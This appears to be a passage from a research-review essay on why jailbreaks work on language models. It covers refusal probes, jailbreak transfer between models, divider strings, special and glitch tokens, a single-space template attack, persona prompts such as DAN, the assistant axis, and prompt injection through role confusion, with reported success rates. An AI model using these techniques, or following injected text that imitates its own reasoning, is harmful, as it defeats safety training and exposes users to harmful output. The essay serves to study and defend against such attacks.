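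Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

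Probes trained on examples of every method were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. The researchers then trained new probes with one of the ten most successful methods left out, and tested them on that method. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Random guessing would score 50%. The best results came from Ministral 8B, which had no special safety training, and no type of probe averaged more than 64% on any of the other four models.

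Kirch, Field and Casper found a similar drop on Gemma 7B alone in an earlier, 2024 version of the study. Their simplest probe's accuracy fell from 93% on familiar methods to 64% on unfamiliar ones, in tests with equal numbers of successes and failures.

A probe can score well by learning clues that have nothing to do with why a jailbreak works. If persona prompts often succeed, for example, it might just learn to recognise personas. Kirch and colleagues checked for this by using the probes to change the models' activations. Their most effective type of probe raised the average rate at which the models complied with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, or lowered it to about 5%. The probes had therefore detected something that affects refusal, even if it didn't carry over to other jailbreak methods.

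The two groups asked different questions, so both results can be right. Ball and colleagues showed that one intervention can block many jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues showed that the signs of success for some jailbreaks don't reliably predict success for others. Both results would occur if different prompts reduced refusal in different ways. Kirch and colleagues also accept that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect. Their result suggests that experience with personas may be a poor guide to which respellings will work.

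### Why some jailbreaks work on several models

Some jailbreaks written for one model also work on others, which is surprising if each one exploits an accidental gap in a particular company's safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this transfer across 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. A jailbreak's strength was the average of its ten scores. It counted as a success on another model if the best of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

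They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly to it. The similarity score was the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the two lists share 60 prompts, for example, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43.

Strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that were more alike. Transfer was never poor between very similar models, though it was also good between some dissimilar ones. To test whether similarity was the cause, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator were then more likely to work on the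 model it had copied, even though the imitator's training included none of that model's responses to harmful requests.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and not merely because safety training fails to generalise. The imitation experiment makes it unlikely that each jailbreak exploits an isolated gap in one model, but it is weaker evidence against mismatched generalisation. Two models that represent text in similar ways may also apply their safety training to unfamiliar text in similar ways, and so fail on the same prompts. The two explanations would then be compatible, because the shared representations would explain where safety training stops working.

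Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied transfer more closely in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of two small models and 100 for each of two larger ones. A program optimised each suffix for one harmful question, and the researchers tested whether it also worked on others. They measured refusal with a dot product, as in the toy example, and recorded how far each suffix lowered it.

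When they combined several measures in one statistical model, this reduction was the strongest predictor of success for three of the four language models. Changes in directions unrelated to refusal also helped predict success, which is more evidence that a single direction can't be the whole explanation. Whether two questions had similar meanings mattered much less. But all the measures together left most of the variation unexplained. Their pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit where 0 means no better than predicting from the average success rate alone, ranged from 0.07 to 0.28 across the four language models.

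Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, the harder of the two small models to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. A jailbreaker who practises on an easy model may therefore learn tricks that fail on a harder one.

### Out of which distribution?

A prompt can be out of distribution for the original training or for the safety training. If it is unlike anything in the original training, the model probably can't understand it. Mismatched generalisation requires a prompt that is familiar from the original training but unfamiliar from the safety training. Pliny's phrase makes sense only if it refers to this kind of prompt.

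The results from Wei and colleagues show that a prompt's strangeness alone is a poor predictor of success. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, so "water the garden" becomes "jngre gur tneqra".

| Form of the request | GPT-4: succeeded / refused / unclear | Claude v1.3: succeeded / refused / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% / 94% / 3% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% / 84% / 6% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
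| ROT13 | 16% / 22% / 62% | 3% / 6% / 91% |
| Base64, question and answer | 34% / 66% / 0% | 38% / 56% / 6% |
| AIM persona, in fluent English | 75% / 19% / 6% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

ROT13 avoided most refusals, but usually because the models didn't understand the request. Leetspeak was readable and clearly odd, yet it succeeded on only two more requests than plain English with GPT-4, and on none with Claude. The most successful prompt in the table for GPT-4 was written in ordinary sentences, so a prompt doesn't need to look strange to work. Most of the strange prompts here achieved little.

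Adversarial suffixes are a stricter test because they all look like nonsense. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues compared the three most successful suffixes for each model with the three least successful. The best ones greatly reduced the activations' match with the refusal direction, while the worst barely changed it, so something more specific than strangeness must separate them. This counts against the idea that a divider works just by disrupting the text, since most disruptions should then work about equally well.

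AIM could also be called out of distribution. Its sentences were fluent, but GPT-4's safety training may have included few requests inside a long story about an amoral character, while Claude's training had probably covered that kind of role-play. This would reasonably explain why the same prompt worked on GPT-4 and failed on Claude. It also means that people can't tell whether a prompt is out of distribution from how odd it looks.

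Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so outsiders can't measure how far a prompt is from it. They have to infer the distance from whether the prompt worked, but if every successful prompt counts as out of distribution, no result could disprove the explanation. A fair test would use an open model with published safety data. Researchers would measure how well the model understands each form of text and how often that form appears in the safety data, use both measurements to predict which forms will weaken refusals, and only then test those predictions.

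## What do divider strings and odd tokens do to a model?

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. It handles a row of symbols differently from a sentence, so Pliny is right that a divider adds something unusual to the token stream, but it's much less clear that this weakens refusals.

### How a tokenizer splits a divider

Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Developers start with single characters and count how often each neighbouring pair occurs in a large sample of text. They merge the most common pair into a new token and repeat the process until the vocabulary is large enough. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. The tokenizer later applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. For example, the letters t, h and e might first become "th" and "e", and then "the".

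Exact splits vary between models, but these are typical:

| Text | Possible split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| water the garden | water · the · garden | 3 |
| A row of ten hyphens | The whole row | 1 |
| =.= tea =.= | = · . · = · tea · = · . · = | 7 |

The hyphens fit into one token because programmers and web writers use such rows constantly. The third string breaks into more tokens, but each one is common. Most dividers, then, combine common tokens in an unusual order. A divider on its own line also barely changes how the tokenizer splits the request around it.

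A divider could still affect a refusal in several ways, possibly all at once. It could shift the model's activations away from the pattern that leads to a refusal. The model could read it as a boundary and treat the text after it as a new document or another speaker's words. If the prompt asks for a divider in the answer, the divider could mark a point where the answer changes course.

### Special tokens and the refusal boundary

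The best evidence that meaningless tokens can shift a model's activations comes from special tokens, which software adds to mark things like the start of a user's turn. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) added copies of the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops, to 128 harmful requests and tested them on 12 open models, all now old.

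The researchers compared activations for 256 pairs of requests that differed by only a few words, one harmful and one harmless. In two models they examined closely, the two groups separated clearly after safety training but not before. Adding end-of-sequence tokens moved both groups towards the border between them, which is probably related to the refusal direction. The shift was clear in Llama 2 7B and weaker in Gemma 7B. The added tokens received little attention in the one attention head the researchers examined, which may be why the models could still follow the question.

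With these tokens added, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 0% to 71% on Vicuna 7B and 9% on Llama 2 7B, but only to 0.8% on Llama 2 13B. The comparison was uneven because the researchers tried every number of added tokens from 1 to 19 and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. A request could succeed with five tokens and fail with six. In a fairer test, adding a fixed number of tokens to an existing automated attack raised its success rate by more than 20 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, but made little difference on four models where the attack already worked well.

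Yu, Luo and colleagues then tried other tokens on Gemma 2B. Start-of-sequence tokens and the token for unknown text helped the attack somewhat. Commas, full stops, the words "the" and "that", and two very rare tokens didn't help, and tended to make it less successful. The result comes from one small model, but it is evidence against the idea that any interruption or unusual token will weaken a refusal. It also agrees with the earlier finding that a random suffix leaves the refusal direction almost unchanged.

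Companies can block this trick fairly easily because their software determines what counts as a special token. If a user types the characters that spell a special token, the software can delete them or encode them as ordinary text. Yu, Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 report that OpenAI filtered out its end-of-text token on the ChatGPT website.

Other systems still let such tokens through two years later. At the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*. According to the abstract, reposted in cysecstream's *black hat europe 2025 token injection* (2026), a single prompt made only of special tokens could crash the software that runs a model or interfere with its chats. The affected platforms included Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and Meta AI. There doesn't seem to be a public survey of which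 companies strip these tokens now. Stripping them would still leave dividers made of ordinary symbols.

### Glitch tokens and unfamiliar splits

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that some entries in a model's ordinary vocabulary, called glitch tokens, appeared too rarely in the original training text for the model to learn a stable representation of them. In *GlitchPatch*, for example, a model described "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a game about building forts. When the researchers added a space to make "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons.

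Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one test on 12% to 20% of tokens. Treating any failure as a glitch is a broad definition, since 15% to 29% of the failures were only in counting.

The researchers then tested whether glitch tokens affect safety. They put a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests per model, and three models gave unsafe answers to an average of 23.4% of them. When the researchers replaced the glitch tokens, where they could, with ordinary tokens that spelled the same text, the rate fell to 6.1%, so the way the text was split into tokens must have caused the difference. The researchers didn't report how often the models answered the requests with no odd string at all, so it's unclear how much the strings affected safety overall.

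An earlier paper from the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reported an average unsafe rate of 96%. Editing the models' representations of the tokens lowered the rate to 3%. The gap between 96% and 23% may come from the choice of tokens or prompts. The group reported the problem to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Glitch tokens are therefore the strongest support for Pliny's talk of unusual tokens, but the effect applies only to dividers that contain one. A jailbreaker who tries hundreds of symbols and keeps the ones that work might well find some glitch tokens by accident.

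In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models handle familiar text surprisingly well when it is split in ways they never saw in training, though they do worse as the splits become more unusual. Splitting words into single characters even improved performance on tasks such as string manipulation by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar comparisons in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* and found that the effect depends on the language.

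Zheng and colleagues traced this robustness to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Models with only the original training also understood the text, but they treated the odd splits as spelling mistakes, imitated them and lapsed into nonsense. Assistant training seems to make a model harder to "discombobulate" in this sense. But these experiments measured understanding, and a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it.

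### Dividers that look like boundaries

Writers often use a row of symbols to separate parts of a document. In Markdown, a notation for formatting text, three hyphens draw a line across the page. A model trained on many such documents could learn that the topic, style or author often changes after the line.

In July 2026, people on X noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded oddly to certain dividers. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”*, a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), describes tests that used 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own. Claude itself ran most of the tests. Given a message of only three hyphens and no system prompt, Opus 5 often wrote a complete document, such as a short story or a technical specification.

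Three hyphens, which draw a horizontal line in Markdown, produced answers averaging 1,326 tokens, compared with 96 for two hyphens and 34 for "hi". Two hash signs, which start a heading, averaged 1,849. The author attributed the long answers to Markdown's grammar because the HTML code for the same line didn't trigger them, but three asterisks also draw a line in Markdown and averaged only 254 tokens. The author compared all these inputs using just 72 calls, and ten identical calls with three hyphens gave answers ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

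Other results also suggest that Opus 5 treated the divider as part of an unfinished document. When a message broke off inside a document's header, the model continued from the last characters the user had typed. When plain prose broke off mid-word, the model pointed out the problem all 12 times. Through Anthropic's own service, three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. With a system prompt explaining that a user was chatting through a messaging interface, they produced none in 24 calls.

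Hruss's LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes a similar trigger, a short phrase followed by a dash. One commenter found that the phrase rarely worked without the dash, which is about the closest thing to a test that removes only the divider. But Pollak noted on Substack that open-ended prompts with no divider could cause similar behaviour. Several people couldn't reproduce the glitch on Anthropic's website, and some thought the company had fixed it.

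*GlitchPatch* cites this episode as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but three hyphens are one of the most common strings on the internet, and the model seems to have reacted to them because they were so familiar.

This familiar divider greatly changed what the model wrote, but nobody seems to have measured whether it weakened refusals. Based on two informal probes, Austin's Nerdy Things argued that safety training was still in place. Anthropic's system also stopped 10.7% of the 720 direct calls with a refusal, mostly when the message was an unfinished document. A LessWrong commenter said the trick could get around the model's guardrails, but gave no test results.

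The LessWrong discussion also makes it harder to say which distribution the divider pushed the model towards. Hruss thought Opus 5 was behaving like a model with only the original training, but the text was full of Claude's usual mannerisms. Some commenters also kept getting scenes about mental illness and sycophancy, which they suspected came from safety training.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested separators more carefully on harmless questions. They gave models a few worked examples before each question and changed only the character between the examples, trying 30 in all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. It was 46 for GPT-4o, although that model's worst score, 33%, was far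 below its average of 69%. A larger Llama model was no more consistent.

Line breaks and exclamation marks were among the best separators overall. On a task of looking up words in a list, good separators directed more of the model's attention to the words it needed. A separator can therefore have a large effect by making a prompt's structure clearer rather than by scrambling it.

### Dividers inside the answer

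Some jailbreak prompts ask the model to write the divider itself before it answers. The model calculates the probability of a whole answer, y, to a prompt, x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here, y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything the model has already written in its answer, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all positions. Once the model writes a divider, the divider becomes part of y_<t and can influence every later token.

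Suppose the imaginary chatbot that refuses questions about watering gardens answers a plain question 5% of the time. When asked to begin with a row of symbols, it does so 60% of the time and otherwise refuses immediately. If the chance of an answer after the row is 30%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If the row makes no difference, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%, which is worse than asking plainly. Asking for a divider therefore helps only if the divider raises the chance of an answer enough to make up for the immediate refusals.

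Starting a response with a divider might make a refusal less likely, because refusals usually begin with the first word, and safety training may include few that come after a row of symbols. But an unusual start isn't enough. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, opening with a plain greeting was much less effective than opening with words that sounded like the start of a helpful answer.

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found by accident that a single space can break a model's alignment. An error in another experiment had added a space to the end of Vicuna's chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. The space came exactly where the model's answer begins. The researchers then tested the added space deliberately with 100 harmful requests.

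| Model | Harmful answers, normal template | Harmful answers, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama 7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |

Lin and colleagues traced the effect to the tokenizer. A space usually merges with the word after it, so a lone space is a rare token. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they compared. The added space may lead a model to start a numbered list, and a list is more likely to continue as an answer than as a refusal. Vicuna normally began its responses with a letter or word, but after the added space it began with a number 82% of the time.

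The original Llama fits this explanation less well. Its first token was a space with or without the change, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 92%. The switch may have come slightly later in its answers.

The researchers also greatly reduced the problem through training. They trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 ordinary examples, but put a space before the text for one of them. With the added space, that copy then gave harmful answers 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other. Other punctuation could still make the more resistant copy give harmful answers.

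Some commercial models accept text at the start of their answers through their developer interfaces, so Lin and colleagues tested those too. Adding a space didn't help with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5. A single hyphen, about the shortest possible divider, raised the rate of apparently harmful answers from 0% to 18% for Claude and from 19% to 35% for GPT-3.5. These figures are probably too high, because punctuation often produced gibberish, and the judge only checked for the usual words of a refusal. People using a chat window can't add this text directly, so they have to persuade the model to write the opening itself.

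Austin's Nerdy Things reports a stranger effect with Opus 5. Twice, partway through an answer, the model wrote a tag that normally opens its private reasoning, then treated everything above the tag as a message from the user. In one case, it had invented someone's story about making mooncakes for their grandmother, then gave that person advice about the dough. A marker inside an answer can evidently change how a model interprets what it has already written, though two cases can't show how often this happens or whether it affects refusals.

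### Testing Pliny's account

Pliny's idea that a divider resets the model is a metaphor, and nobody seems to have measured such a reset directly. A divider doesn't erase the earlier tokens, so a reset could at most mean that they have less influence on what follows. The models tested by Yu, Luo and colleagues still answered a question followed by the end-of-sequence token, which should be the most likely divider to cause a reset because it marks where a text stops.

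The Latent Space host's question, whether Pliny has a science for choosing dividers or just some favourites, is easier to test. Lu, Wang and colleagues studied it in *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023), using harmless tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. They placed random tokens between the text and the answer, where people would normally write something like "Answer:". Across nine tasks and eight models, a random string had a better than 40% chance of beating the one people had chosen. They improved results further by generating 160 strings and keeping the one that scored best on 64 examples. If refusals behave similarly, people could find good dividers by trying many strings and recording the results, without a special feel for symbols.

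Tests of Pliny's own prompts are inconclusive. F41LUR3-F1R57, a little-known site that sells security services, tested prompts from Pliny's public collection on two models. By a broad measure of success, they worked 73% of the time on DeepSeek v3.2 and 63% on Nemotron-3-Super. By a strict measure, the order reversed, with 30% on DeepSeek and 50% on Nemotron. The site describes this as a test of all 149 prompts, but gives results for only 30 per model. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 73% is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 86%.

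The site classified 61% of the prompts in the collection as imposing a persona and 24% as reversing the meaning of a request or refusal. It didn't test the prompts with only their dividers removed, so the successes could have come entirely from the other parts.

A proper test would change only the divider, and the competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Divider deleted | Random symbols instead | Ordinary heading instead |
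|---|---|---|---|
| Strange tokens unsettle the model | Success falls | Success recovers | Success stays low |
| The divider looks like a boundary | Success falls | Success stays low | Success recovers |
| The model recognises Pliny's own string | Success falls | Success stays low | Success stays low |
| Other parts of the prompt do the work | No change | No change | No change |

Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for dividers in the answer, where a divider's position may matter more than its symbols. No published study seems to have made either comparison for Pliny's prompts.

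Pliny's story about their divider appearing in unrelated WhatsApp messages is also just an anecdote. It is plausible, since models learn what jailbreaks look like. One LessWrong commenter who tried the Opus 5 trick got back a mock jailbreak prompt, with mysterious symbols and orders to abandon the Claude persona. But that doesn't show that any model has memorised Pliny's string, or that the string would weaken a refusal if it had.

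## Why do personas and roles change what a model will say?

The best-known persona jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told ChatGPT to play an AI with no rules. Shen and colleagues traced its spread by sorting their 1,405 jailbreak prompts into groups with similar wording. Only 11 of the 131 groups had nine or more prompts. The DAN group was the oldest and most widely shared. Its first prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord.

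The early DAN prompts mostly described the character and repeated that it didn't have to follow the rules. A later group added more tricks and averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the original. The original versions stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against them.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 groups. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, 69% on average with one, and nearly all of them with the best one. But a persona could also cause a refusal. GPT-3.5 would write political campaign emails when asked plainly, yet under one persona it stayed in character and declined, on the grounds that its "sole purpose" was "satisfying men's desires".

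DAN was the same character for every request. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) instead matched the character to the request, and had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the prompts. They covered 43 kinds of forbidden content and collected 45 answers for each kind from each model.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain request | Harmful answers, automated persona |
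|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.2% | 35.9% |

The judge, also GPT-4, missed about a third of the harmful answers in a check against human labels, so the true rates were probably higher. But some of the highest rates were for xenophobia (96%) and disinformation (83%), where a character only has to voice an opinion. Such an answer can count as harmful without giving anyone much practical help.

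Shah and colleagues estimated that a person needs one to four hours to write a successful persona prompt by hand. Their program wrote one in seconds but succeeded less often. When a person corrected the program's drafts, the work took 10 to 30 minutes and the prompts worked as well as handwritten ones.

### How these prompts fare on newer models

Old persona prompts now almost always fail on leading models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed templates on 7,826 harmful requests. One template was DAN-style role-play, and the others included ciphers and a fake encyclopedia article. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified it as harmful. Across all six templates, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%), and 17 of the same number succeeded on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%).

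Franco pooled the results from the six templates, so there is no separate figure for role-play. But even if every success had come from the role-play template, it would have worked on only about 1% of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.2% with Fable 5.

Framing each request to suit its content worked better in another test, where a language model rewrote each request once using persuasive strategies such as authority, role-play and hypothetical situations. The rewrites succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Opus 4.8, 0.4% with Fable 5 and 7.6% with the newer Fable 5.1. A newer model isn't necessarily harder to persuade, though the size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a different model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1.

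These rates are for the models alone, without the monitoring that a company might add to a product. They are also averages over very different kinds of requests. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 46% of the requests about psychological manipulation, counting both the persuasive rewrites and an automated search. Franco thinks this model is especially weak when a request has a plausible professional or creative excuse.

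### The assistant as one character among many

A model's original training text contains the words of scientists, pirates, fraudsters and many fictional characters. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer who is speaking and what they would say next. Later training makes the helpful assistant the default character. A persona prompt provides evidence that someone else is speaking, which changes the most likely continuation. The instruction to play a part also conflicts with the training to refuse, an example of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

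Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and paired each prompt with 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers that expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those answers. They did the same for answers the models gave as themselves.

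Each role was then a point in activation space. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1.

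The researchers then defined the assistant axis with the same kind of subtraction that Arditi and colleagues had used to find the refusal direction:

v = (average for the default assistant) − (average for all the fully played roles)

The dot product of the model's activations with v might be called an assistant score. The higher the score, the more the activations resemble those of the model in its usual assistant persona rather than those of a model playing another role.

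The axis seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took base versions of Gemma and Llama, which had no assistant training, and pushed their activations towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then completed "My job is to" more often with the work of therapists and consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. Assistant training apparently builds on helpful human characters that the model has already learned from text.

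Pushing the finished chat models the other way made them stop identifying as AIs. In the role of an economist, Qwen normally described itself as a language model developed in China, but after a moderate push it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, poetic prose.

### Drifting away from the default

A model can also move along the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. The assistant score stayed high when the simulated users wanted help with coding or writing, but fell much lower when they discussed their emotional troubles or pressed the model about its consciousness.

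The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's assistant score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues concluded that the latest message affects the score more than the model's previous position does. This doesn't quite fit the idea that a slow jailbreak lowers the score steadily, though the latest message in a real conversation depends on everything before it.

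In one case, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen's assistant score returned to its usual range. When the user next asked about a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs. A persona can evidently wear off if the user goes back to ordinary requests.

More recent models drift too, and coding doesn't always prevent it. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored their usual manner. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models described themselves, so they don't show that the models became easier to jailbreak.

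Lu and colleagues tested whether a low assistant score makes a model more likely to give harmful answers. They gave Qwen each of the 275 roles with a harmless question, then asked a harmful one. The lower the assistant score in the first answer, the more often the second answer was harmful, but the link was only moderate (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, where 1 would be perfect). Leaving the default makes harmful answers possible, but the character also matters. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

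### Holding a model near the assistant

To test persona jailbreaks, the researchers took 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from the dataset by Shah and colleagues. The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona, the models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions. These high jailbreak rates come from open models without reasoning training, and Franco's results for leading commercial models are very different.

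Pushing the models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers. The models usually kept to the subject and gave a harmless answer instead of refusing outright. For example, they suggested a boycott where the persona would have recommended vandalism.

A constant push can spoil ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler method called activation capping. It changes the activations, a, only when the assistant score falls below a chosen floor, τ:

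new a = a − v × min(a · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1, the floor is 2 and the current score is 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the formula adds 0.8 × v and raises the score to 2. If the score is already above 2, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Capping in about an eighth of Qwen's layers and a fifth of Llama's reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. This is good evidence that moving away from the assistant is part of what makes these jailbreaks work, because the intervention was meant to change nothing else. But a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still do so about 32% of the time after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the settings that did best on these same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better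 than it is.

Some of what remains may come from harmful requests that a model will answer while staying close to its usual self. The axis is also a single straight line through a very complicated space, and Lu and colleagues doubt it captures everything about the assistant.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, in more detail, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. They compared the model as itself, as one of four assigned characters and as the author of a story. The assistant and the assigned characters had 30, 44 and 24 features in common in early, middle and late layers, while the assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. The model seems to keep many of the assistant's features and add an "immersive" state when it plays a role, but to keep very few of them when it writes a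 character in a story.

If larger models work the same way, asking a model to be a character and asking it to write about one are different operations, although jailbreakers often treat them as the same trick. Danilov and colleagues studied emotional conversations, not jailbreaks, so nobody yet knows which of the two weakens refusals more.

### Who does the model think is speaking?

Hidden markers called tags label each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside source such as a web page. Reasoning models have another tag for the private reasoning they write before answering. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each piece of text has. For example, the model should be able to use information from a web page but should never follow instructions in it.

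In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked whether models use these tags to tell where text comes from. They thought a model might instead judge by how the text sounds, which they called role confusion.

To measure this, the researchers trained a probe to read from a model's activations which role the model assigns to each token. For each model, they took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text and put every passage inside each of five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool (for outside sources). Because only the tag differed between the five versions of a passage, the probe could learn only the difference that the tag made to the activations. In real conversations, the writing style also differs between roles, so a probe trained on them might have learned to recognise styles instead of tags. For any token, the probe gave five probabilities,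 one for each role, that added up to 100%.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They looked at the probability that the probe gave to the reasoning role:

| Tags around the conversation | Average reasoning probability for the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

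With the correct tags, the user's words averaged 3% and the model's final answers 5%, so the probe could tell the roles apart. Removing the tags made almost no difference. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's, the probe still classified the reasoning as the model's own and gave the user role a probability of 2%. Style outweighed the tags, even though the probe had learned to identify roles only from tags.

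That was one conversation, so the researchers tried a similar test with 200 real conversations on four open models. They took text that users had written and labelled it as coming from a tool. The probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role never got more than 20%.

The probe also helped explain why models give less weight to the end of a long system prompt. The probability it assigned to the system role fell steadily as a text went on, and extra system tags along the way had no effect, so position, like style, affected this probability more than the tags did.

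### From role confusion to jailbreaks

Ye and colleagues then tested an attack in which outside text imitates the model's private reasoning. They tried it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. OpenAI reported that ordinary jailbreaks worked on these models at most 4% of the time. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on three of them and between 17% and 52% of the time on the other three, which were GPT-5 models.

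The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Deliberately absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, as if the models were acting on a conclusion they had already reached. But success fell from 61% to 10% when another language model changed the style of the same arguments so that they no longer sounded like the target's reasoning. Willison (2026) drew the worrying conclusion that models give more weight to the style of a text than to its content.

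The probe's measurements followed the same pattern. The imitations had an average reasoning probability of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the least confusion to 90% in the group with the most. The probe takes its measurement before the model starts writing its answer.

Those 626 attempts combined imitations and reworded versions, which differed in both confusion and success. Part of the rise from 9% to 90% must come from this contrast, so the rise does not measure the probe's accuracy on similar prompts. A further experiment partly addresses this problem by hiding one fixed command in web pages and varying only the wording around it, over 1,000 attempts. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the probe rated the command more like the user's own words. The probe's score still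 predicted success among attempts whose wording attributed the command to the same role. This is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking in the strict sense, but the mechanism appears to be the same.

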